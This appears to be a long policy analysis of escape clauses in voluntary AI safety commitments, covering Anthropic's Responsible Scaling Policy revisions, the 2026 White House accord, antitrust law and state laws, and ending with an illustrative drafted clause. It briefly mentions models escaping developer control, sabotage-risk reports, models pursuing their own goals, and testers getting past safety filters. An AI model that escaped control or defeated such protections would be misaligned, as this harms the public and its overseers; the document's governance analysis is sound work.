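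AI developers face both kinds of pressure. A rival's release takes customers away. A company that only expects its rivals to release may sign customers and rent computing power for an early launch of its own, and then lose more if it holds back after all. Suppose each of three developers loses 3 by holding back, plus 5 for every rival it believes has released or is about to.

| Price of escape | It expects no rival to release | It expects one to | It expects both to |
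|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Holds back | Releases | Releases |
| 10 | Holds back | Holds back | Releases |
| 14 | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |

At a price of 6, if one developer releases by mistake, the other developers' cost of waiting rises to 8 and they release too. At 10, a single lapse doesn't spread, but a rumor that everyone is about to release would still be self-fulfilling. At 14, neither a lapse nor a rumor would lead the others to release.

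A penalty for using an escape clause helps keep one developer's escape from leading to others. Most clauses triggered by competitors remove or reduce that penalty when a rival lapses, which is also when the developer has the most to lose by waiting. Keeping the penalty after a rival's lapse would make escapes less likely to spread, but it would be harder on an honest developer whose rival really had cheated.

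### The case for following a rival

The marginal-risk argument for excusing such a developer is that its restraint may no longer achieve much. Suppose that 100 people want to use AI for an attack. The first unprotected model helps 80 of them, a second helps 10 more who couldn't get or use the first, and a third helps another 5. The third release raises the number of attackers helped from 90 to 95, an increase of less than 6%. If the third developer waits, it gives up revenue, and perhaps influence over the field, for a small gain in safety.

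This argument is sound for some dangers, but the first developer to lapse can't use it, because its release adds 80. A clause that relies on the argument therefore needs a reliable way to establish who lapsed first, which is difficult if each company blames another.

It also works badly when developers are deciding whether to withdraw a model. Once all three models are out, a developer that withdrew its model alone might reduce the number of dangerous users by only about 5, and could reasonably decide against it. The number falls by 95 only if all three withdraw. If each developer considers only its own contribution, all three can estimate it correctly and still leave the danger in place.

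The argument is weakest when the danger comes from the models themselves. An attacker can substitute one model for another. But if each model has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, adding a second raises the total risk from 1% to 1.99%, and the second model is no safer because a rival was careless. A competitor clause is therefore much easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on the threshold for automated AI research, which mostly concerns loss of control.

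### Who could check on a rival

Anyone can test a rival's model once it is on sale. Models that a company is still training or uses only internally are harder to check, and applying a competitor clause to them requires someone with access inside the rival company.

Many people in the industry acknowledge that no such system exists. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI progress deliberately. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement describes companies and countries as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools, but does not commit anyone to slowing down once they exist.

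The statement may still have some effect. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, meaning that everyone knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on. As Obstfeld's model makes clear, if developers escape partly because they expect others to, learning that the others would also rather hold back makes the first escape less likely. But the signatories were employees speaking for themselves, and a company can act against the wishes of its chief scientist. Schulman also wanted AI companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government gets involved.

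The evaluators with employee-like access whom Amodei proposed in September 2026 come closest to supplying the proof of competitors' conduct that a competitor clause lacks. But Anthropic has accepted them on its own, so while they can reassure its rivals, they can't tell Anthropic what those rivals are doing. If similar access to all four rivals in the earlier example raised the chance of proof from 80% to 95% for each, the second form would bind 81% of the time, about twice as often as before.

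The evaluators would also need permission to share their conclusions without revealing the evidence. For most clauses, it would be enough to say whether a company had kept its commitments. Evaluators who worked at several companies could judge them all by the same standard, but every company would worry about what they might disclose to the others.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, which brings in outside auditors at more companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently, and a board committee that receives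 the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord gave no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. The first two columns of the table follow Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The third column covers what a competitor could learn from each step.

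| Deadline | Commitment | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That the company says it has one |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | What the company plans to do, and when |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Their content, if the company publishes them |
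| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Very little, unless the board publishes its findings |

These steps could make each company safer, but they provide little of the evidence about rivals that a competitor clause needs. Each company hires its own auditor, and the accord has the auditor report to that company's board. The standards due in January are also internal, so good reports on two developers may not mean the same thing. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline. A developer that wanted proof about its rivals by February would probably not have it.

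Neither Mascellino nor Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, mentions terms for suspending the commitments or leaving the accord. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. The lack of terms for suspension or exit matters less than it would in a trade treaty, because the companies promised to check their models but not to hold any back. But it leaves the signatories without an agreed way to respond to one another. If a company hasn't hired an auditor by New Year's Day, each of the other five must decide for itself whether that is a lapse, a delay or a sign that the accord is over.

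The task force could in principle settle such questions. In October it told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), and those reports could eventually help show whether a developer had lapsed. But the force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so a company that refused to answer would mainly risk displeasing the administration.

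Another candidate is a self-regulatory organization, a body that an industry sets up to police its own members. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House AI task force, may allow the leading companies to create one for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Such a body could apply one standard to all its members and announce when one failed to meet it. However, its members would be judging a competitor, and each would gain from a finding that released it from its own promise. The body would therefore need staff whom no single company could overrule.

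None of these arrangements covers every rival. All six signatories are American companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). A clause that required proof about every serious competitor would also have to cover Chinese developers, so it could leave the American companies free of their commitments even if all six were careful.

### When rivals may agree to slow down

Even with perfect verification, American developers would face a legal problem under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn a plain agreement to limit output without weighing its benefits, and a promise among rivals to release nothing before a certain date resembles one.

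On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work need not wait for one. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, has expressed doubts, so developers can't count on a waiver.

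The subscribers may find their case hard to prove. Rivals can say similar things in public, or even act alike, without having agreed on anything. They can also jointly ask the government for rules that would restrict competition, a right that the Supreme Court recognized in 1961. That right protects appeals such as the July statement reasonably well, but it protects private talks about launch dates much less. Duball reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters after the September meeting that developers were "moving together as one", which probably didn't help the developers.

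A good motive is a weak defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society whose code of ethics barred members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. A developer that defended an agreement with competitors by saying a race would produce dangerous models would be making a similar argument. Its lawyers could try to present the agreement as a safety standard, which courts treat more leniently.

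The best argument for an antitrust exemption is the risk of private lawsuits. Regulators could issue guidance on what the government intends to prosecute, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, who can recover three times their losses. Because the companies have hundreds of millions of users, even a small loss per user would add up to an enormous claim. Cautious lawyers might therefore advise against the talks that a joint slowdown needs, whatever the regulators said. Reliable protection from private suits would require a statute.

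The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question nonetheless opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance. There are good reasons to be wary of an exemption. Companies allowed to discuss when to release their models could also use the meetings to avoid competing on price or quality, and outsiders would struggle to tell a delay for safety from a delay for profit. The largest developers might also agree on standards that a newcomer couldn't afford to meet. And much safety work needs no exemption, because rivals can usually share information about dangerous flaws and develop testing methods together, then decide separately what to release.

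An exemption is therefore most useful for the narrow task of agreeing when to slow down and when to resume. Resuming may carry more legal risk, since the companies would have to discuss something close to a common launch date. An independent body could reduce the risk by collecting each company's evidence in confidence and announcing only whether the agreed condition held. Some risk would remain because the companies would still have agreed on the condition. Courts have shielded some stock exchange rules from antitrust suits because a statute puts those rules under a regulator's supervision. A self-regulatory organization for AI could not make that argument if it answered only to a task force without statutory powers.

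Antitrust law also favors a promise to hold back unless a rival lapses over one that depends on proof about every rival. Under the first, a developer can watch public releases and decide alone, which the law generally permits. The second requires rivals to share information about unreleased models, which is the kind of exchange that worries antitrust lawyers most. If developers adopt identical clauses after private talks, however, a court could treat even the first form as part of an agreement.

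## Changing the commitment itself

A developer that can rewrite its own promise at any time doesn't need an escape clause. To use a clause, it would have to show that the trigger had occurred, follow the procedure and bear the escape cost, and the promise would bind it again afterwards. It can amend the promise without meeting any of these requirements, and the original obligation does not resume.

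Amendment therefore limits how large a penalty an escape clause can impose. In the earlier two-developer example, a penalty of 12 for using the clause deterred small escapes and allowed large ones. Suppose either developer could also rewrite its own obligations, losing 5 through bad publicity, and the other tolerated the change. Neither would accept a penalty of 12 to suspend a promise it could delete for a loss of 5, and raising the penalty to 20 would make no difference.

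Trade law deals with this by also requiring a government to compensate its main suppliers when it permanently raises a tariff ceiling. When a company amends its safety framework, there is no counterparty that could demand compensation. The main downsides for the company are damage to its reputation and the time the revision takes.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's policy is the best case to study because the company publishes every version with a list of changes. The first version used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. The models of 2023 were at ASL-2, and more dangerous ones would need the stricter protections of ASL-3. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models before it could put the required protections in place.

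The policy also specified how Anthropic would notice in time. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute quadrupled. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic would design the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level, so a model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could grow fourfold before the next and reach only about two-thirds of that level.

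Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. In a footnote, it also rejected an argument on which later versions depended. When Anthropic assessed how much danger a model added, it would not count other companies' models as part of the background risk. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic made an allowance for a reckless rival only in the clause for extreme emergencies.

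Under the same document, the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so all of this was provisional. Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental.

### Looser and stricter at once

Later versions both tightened and loosened the policy. The table leaves out versions 3.1 and 3.3, which mostly clarified or redefined thresholds. It relies mainly on the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

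| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Routine tests every six months instead of three; a broader escape clause for a rival's lapse | A new threshold for AI research ability; written reports on capabilities and protections |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | No promise to define the next safety level in advance | A new threshold for help to state weapons programs |
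| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No unilateral promise to pause | Regular risk reports; a minimum level of protection whatever rivals do |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Nothing | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | At least 200 employees, instead of all regular staff, see fully unredacted reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

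Some changes are hard to classify. Version 3.0 had a threshold for models that could significantly help expert teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The current threshold is harder to meet in that a model must be able to replace scarce world-class specialists, but easier in that the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19.

Version 2.0 shows how an amendment can deal with a past breach. Anthropic reviewed its first year and found four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, although the wording arguably required an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area weren't designed to give the sixfold margin. The company deserves credit for reporting these lapses, which outsiders could hardly have discovered, and it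 was probably right that they posed little risk. But in three of the four cases, its remedy included changing the policy's text. It doubled the testing interval, clarified the wording about tasks and dropped the numerical margin, which it said nobody could yet estimate with confidence.

The two revisions of spring 2025 came just before the stricter obligations took effect. On March 31, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before building models that needed the one below, explaining that thresholds don't fall naturally into levels. The old promise would have required it to define ASL-4 by May, when it activated the ASL-3 protections.

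On May 14, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 with those protections, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the filters than from theft. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that there was confusion inside the company about the standard. Some staff thought it required that even technical employees with authorized access be unable to steal a model, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available.

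The argument about insiders may well be correct, but people outside the company could not have told an honest correction from a convenient escape. Either way, the company would have relaxed a requirement a week before a launch and given a plausible reason. A notice period would have made a convenient escape less useful while still allowing an honest correction.

### Replacing the promise to pause

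By early 2026, Anthropic was close to triggering another obligation. Under its old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

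Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the change wasn't simply a way to avoid the work. Karnofsky also says he had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025. Still, the change meant the company no longer had to make a judgment that it was finding hard to make in its own favor.

Version 3.0 replaced the unilateral promise to pause with the minimum protections, competitor-dependent commitments and risk reports described earlier. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which the company grades itself.

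The roadmap has produced at least one result. Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program combined. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. However, the company chose goals it thought it could reach, and missing this one would not have held back any model.

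Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests had left it in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. The federal government had turned toward competitiveness and growth. And the protections planned for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organization, had for instance described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Doing so would have been worse than the rewrite, because outsiders would have struggled to notice it.

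The company's main reason was that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. The escape clause in the old footnote would not have let Anthropic act on such a general forecast, because it applied only if a specific rival had crossed a threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to. Amending the policy did not require that condition to be met.

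Karnofsky explains why Anthropic didn't keep the old policy and wait until it needed the escape clause. Its staff would have had two incompatible plans, one listing achievable goals and the other listing whatever would make the risk very low. He also doubts that using the clause would have alarmed anyone. With the evidence so unclear, he expected other companies to learn that a developer could drop its commitments when they became inconvenient without anyone reacting.

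His second point is a serious problem for any clause whose only penalty is publicity. METR's early wording, which Karnofsky quotes, would have required a developer to admit that its work was no longer safe. He now thinks that wording was based on too much confidence in how clearly tests would reveal danger. If the public is indifferent to the admission, the developer faces little penalty, however stern the clause's wording.

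### A broken promise or an honest correction

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises other people had relied on. He doesn't think the company should have paused just because it once said it would, and he credits it with admitting the change early instead of silently breaking its word later. But he argues that a company should still face the consequences of having made a promise, even when it is right to abandon it.

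There is good evidence that people took the promise seriously. When a critic said the 2023 policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, concedes that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He calls this "pretty poor judgement" and includes himself in the criticism.

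Mowshowitz also points to a change in substance. The old footnote excused Anthropic for following a careless rival, on the grounds that following would add little risk. Under the new policy, Anthropic may be the first to cross a threshold, when the added risk could be large. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it has a clear lead partly answers this objection, but it doesn't apply in a close race.

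Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but defended the release would not have the same effect. They were less worried than others, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They value the new reports, especially for covering models used inside the company, but fear that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

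They also identify promises Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. These would have put little burden on the company. Their absence weakens the argument that competition forced the whole change, because a company can require board approval whatever its competitors do.

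Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern in a TIME report that Mowshowitz quotes. Without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. Losing that alarm matters, but the thresholds had not worked well as alarms. Anthropic had already come close to some of them without being able to tell whether it had crossed them.

Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that rigid promises can do harm. He thought a pause under the old policy would have badly damaged the company and brought little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's models fell short of the thresholds that would require a pause, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad in itself.

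In the formal model's terms, Mowshowitz wants companies to face a penalty for amending a commitment even when the change is justified, while Karnofsky wants the penalty to depend on whether the change is good. Karnofsky's standard would be better if outsiders could reliably tell good changes from bad ones, but they often can't, because the company holds most of the evidence. A general presumption against loosening is a crude penalty, but it is almost the only one available for a voluntary policy.

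Karnofsky replies to the charge that a revisable commitment is worthless by noting that this one was hard to revise and took about a year of effort. He also believes the old policy led to protections against misuse that Anthropic would not otherwise have achieved, because it made many departments work toward a public goal. This is an insider's judgment, but it is plausible, and it suggests that a promise can change a company's behavior for years before the company amends it. The year of effort is less reassuring, because nothing in the policy required it, and Karnofsky would like future revisions to be somewhat easier.

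Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt the company. The training delay announced in November 2026 is the first event to come close to meeting this test. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that it will last until at least January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. But the delay is short and did not hurt Anthropic's shares. Nolan adds that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally, so restraint may also have helped repair its reputation.

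The delay does show that Anthropic can hold back without having promised to. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary, and he still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. That matters because Amodei's willingness to stop depends entirely on this belief, and he has not said what evidence would change it.

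### Who can amend the policy

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the date it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

This is better than quiet editing, and readers can use the written record to trace how the promises changed. But the trust can't veto an amendment, though it can veto some risk reports. Anthropic doesn't have to get any outsider's agreement or consult the public first, and it could release a model under a weaker policy on the same day it publishes that policy.

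The policy also treats all amendments alike, whether they loosen or tighten it. It requires the changelog to record what changed, but doesn't require a justification. In practice, Anthropic usually explains its revisions, some of them at length. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists the changes since the previous report, though they had already taken effect by then.

In its roadmap, Anthropic says it will strive to avoid making a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. The wording is soft, but it addresses the right problem. The policy itself has no such rule. If one had applied to the policy's thresholds and protections, Anthropic would have had to explain the May 2025 change better than it did, including whether it could have met the original standard.

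### What the laws require

Recent laws on safety frameworks require developers to disclose changes to their frameworks, but generally don't stop them from making changes. The table covers the rules in California, New York and the European Union. The EU rules come from the safety chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act.

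| | When the developer must disclose a change | Must it give reasons? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Within 30 days of a material change, to the public | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Within 30 days of a material change, to the public | Yes | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU Code of Practice | Within five business days of confirming the update, to the EU's AI Office | Yes, in a changelog | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |

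Under California's SB 53, a developer could weaken its framework on the first of the month, release a model on the second and publish its reasons on the thirtieth. Anthropic's own rule on timing is stricter, requiring the company to publish an amendment by the day the change takes effect. SB 53 usefully requires a justification but doesn't give the state the power to reject it.

SB 53 does penalize a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, or that makes materially false or misleading statements about following it. This makes a quiet breach riskier, but the law doesn't penalize an open amendment, so a developer that expects to miss a requirement has a legal reason to rewrite it first. The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation. The law's framework rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, all of which take in $1 million in less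 than a day. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty.

New York's legislators revised the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so it has much the same gap. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit could reveal that a developer had departed from its framework without saying so. It would be less effective against an open amendment, unless the auditor compared the developer's conduct with the old text as well as the new one.

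The EU's rules come closest to limiting what an amendment may do. Companies that sign the Code commit to keeping their frameworks state of the art, and to going ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic signed in 2025, so it still has a kind of conditional promise to hold back, though it removed one from its own policy. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and can amend those too. But the AI Office sees the unredacted framework and can question a change, and the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk still applies if a company abandons the Code. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

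These laws may not cover the most important promises. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't necessarily change the document the law covers. Other developers could do the same, keeping their legal framework modest and putting more ambitious promises in a document they can rewrite freely. A law that penalizes developers for missing their own targets gives them a reason to do this.

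Ambiguous wording can make even the legal duty hard to enforce. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as having high cybersecurity ability, without the protections against misaligned behavior that its framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that those protections applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. Although this was a private group's complaint and not an enforcement case, it shows the difficulty a prosecutor would face, because the company that wrote the framework can say what an ambiguous sentence meant and then amend it to match.

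### Promises meant to last until regulation

A commitment can also specify when it will end, which should make it harder to abandon early. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included testing their models before release, protecting unreleased model weights and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. The companies intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Nine more companies joined over the following year.

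This end condition has a sensible purpose, which is to keep the voluntary promise in place until the law is ready to replace it. Unlike a fixed date, the condition doesn't leave a period with no rules if legislators are slow. It also prevents a company from citing commercial pressure or a change of government as a reason to stop.

But the commitments don't specify who decides when the condition has been met. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers safety frameworks and serious incidents but doesn't require companies to mark AI-generated content. It is also a state law, whereas the companies made their promises to the federal government. One company could reasonably conclude that its commitments had partly ended while another concluded that all of them still applied, and neither would have to announce its view.

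Companies also kept their commitments unevenly while those commitments clearly applied. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A low score doesn't prove a breach, because a company may protect its weights well and disclose little about it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a company from one that had dropped its commitment.

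The commitments had no procedure for amendment or withdrawal, so a company that lost interest could stop reporting on them. In March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed a reference to the commitments from its website, TechCrunch reported. Anthropic said that it remained committed to them and would make this clearer. Readers could not tell from the website alone whether the company had withdrawn or had only tidied a page. If the commitments had required companies to give notice before withdrawing, Anthropic would still have been bound by them after removing the text without notice.

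## Drafting an escape clause for an AI safety commitment

The clause below combines an end date, an outside finding and a financial penalty, which none of the company clauses does. It is an illustration with invented figures, written for the developer in the opening case, which has promised not to release a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon until its protections work.

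| Field | Illustrative term |
|---|---|
| Obligation covered | The duty to keep such a model off public sale until protections stop 99% of dangerous requests. Every other duty stays in force |
| Trigger | A rival's model on public sale matches the developer's on a named biology test, and testers get past the rival's protections at least half the time |
| Who decides | Three outside evaluators with fixed terms, within 10 days |
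| Notice | To the evaluators on filing, and to the public 7 days before release |
| Minimum | Protections still stop 95% of dangerous requests, and the model's weights stay secret |
| Cost | A $400 million deposit, which the developer loses if it makes a false claim or skips the clause |
| Duration | 90 days, or less if the rival fixes its model, with one extension of up to 45 days |
| Duty to restore | On the last day, full protections or withdrawal from sale |
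| Review | Different evaluators publish their findings within 60 days of the end |
| Reuse | None for 180 days, for any model, and no loosening of the suspended duty in that time |

### What the developer may suspend, and on what evidence

A developer can only suspend a promise that it has made. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on their policies for halting development until protections were adequate. Eight scored 25% or less, and none scored above 50%. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves it so much discretion that it would hardly need an escape clause. OpenAI promised to halt development at critical thresholds but didn't address withdrawing a model already on sale. Without a duty to withdraw, a developer could keep selling a model released during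 a suspension after the suspension ended.

A clause that covered the whole framework would help in emergencies nobody foresaw, but a developer could use it to relax its defenses against theft because a rival had taken its customers. This clause prevents that by covering a single duty, but drafters would need a separate clause for every other duty that might need one. They could also add a small allowance for ordinary failures, following the cap-and-escape pattern that Beshkar and Bond describe in trade.

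The trigger could be commercial harm, a general judgment that rivals are dangerous, or a test result. Commercial harm is closest to what the developer cares about, but it is hard to verify. A general judgment can take account of anything relevant, but it lets the developer decide what counts as relevant. A test is narrower and may miss a real emergency, but outsiders can repeat it. Finke notes the same tension between accuracy and verifiability in conditions for relaxing an AI treaty, and puts accuracy first. An escape clause should probably favor verifiability, because the developer applies the condition and gains from any vagueness in it.

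If an escape clause relies on a test comparing two developers' models, it should require the same testers to spend the same number of hours on each. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's protections, and no tester got past them on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If the clause allowed unequal testing, a developer could make a rival look careless just by hiring more testers to attack its model.

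### Who decides, and what stays in force

A company's board can decide quickly whether an escape clause applies and can see all the evidence, but it would be judging its own case. A government agency could refuse without fearing for its income, though it might be slow or political. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that the government be able to block dangerous releases in four areas of risk, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. An agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration could do the testing, as could private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Either could also decide whether a company may use its escape clause.

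Few such bodies exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's policy proposals, says that the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions mostly have yet to be built. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help by committing to work with outside reviewers, which would show new organizations that there is demand for them.

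The evaluators who work inside the companies are the best available substitute. Anthropic gives its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, and a day after Anthropic announced this, OpenAI promised to match it, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). People who already know the models could plausibly rule on a claim in ten days. They need fixed terms so the developer can't dismiss them while a claim is pending. If they miss the deadline, the claim fails. This is hard on an honest developer with slow evaluators, but the alternative would reward a dishonest developer for giving evaluators more documents than they can review in time.

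The clause could define the minimum protection in three ways. OpenAI's standard of staying safer than the rival adjusts automatically but can fall very low. Anthropic's standard of keeping its existing protections is firmer but may not suit more dangerous models. A fixed figure is the easiest to check. For example, if the clause lowered the share of dangerous requests that must be blocked from 99% to 95%, five in a hundred would get through instead of one. But attackers learn, so the evaluators would have to repeat the measurement during the suspension.

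The developer should also try a substitute before it suspends a commitment. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, quotes an Anthropic provision for interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance" but were faster or simpler to put in place. The idea is good, but the procedure is weak because Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approved the measures themselves. In the illustration, the outside evaluators would decide whether a substitute was good enough.

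### How the suspension begins and ends

The remaining fields, apart from the cost, have simpler trade-offs.

| Field | Option | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Public, before release | Critics can object in time | Attackers learn that protections will weaken |
| Notice | Confidential until release | Speed and secrecy | Only the evaluators can object |
| Duration | Fixed | Anyone can check it | It may not match the need |
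| Duration | Until the rival improves | It matches the need | The rival may never improve |
| Restoration | Automatic | The developer can't put it off | Customers may lose a service overnight |
| Restoration | On the evaluators' order | They can arrange an orderly return | They face pressure to wait |
| Review | By those who approved the claim | They know the facts | They are judging their own decision |
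| Review | By different evaluators | They have no decision to defend | More people see the secrets |
| Reuse | A waiting period | It needs no proof | It can block a second real emergency |
| Reuse | A larger deposit each time | It leaves a way out | Rich developers can keep paying |

Finke warns that interested parties can organize around a fixed expiry date. Under an escape clause, those parties would be the developer and every customer who had come to rely on the model, and they would all ask for more time. The illustrative clause therefore allows only one extension and requires fresh evidence for it.

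Restoring the commitment could eventually be automatic. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that owners of specially equipped chips could make time-limited commitments that the hardware would enforce. It also notes that anyone willing to break the rules openly could switch to ordinary chips. For a model on public sale, a simpler method would be to have customer access expire on day 90 unless the evaluators renew it.

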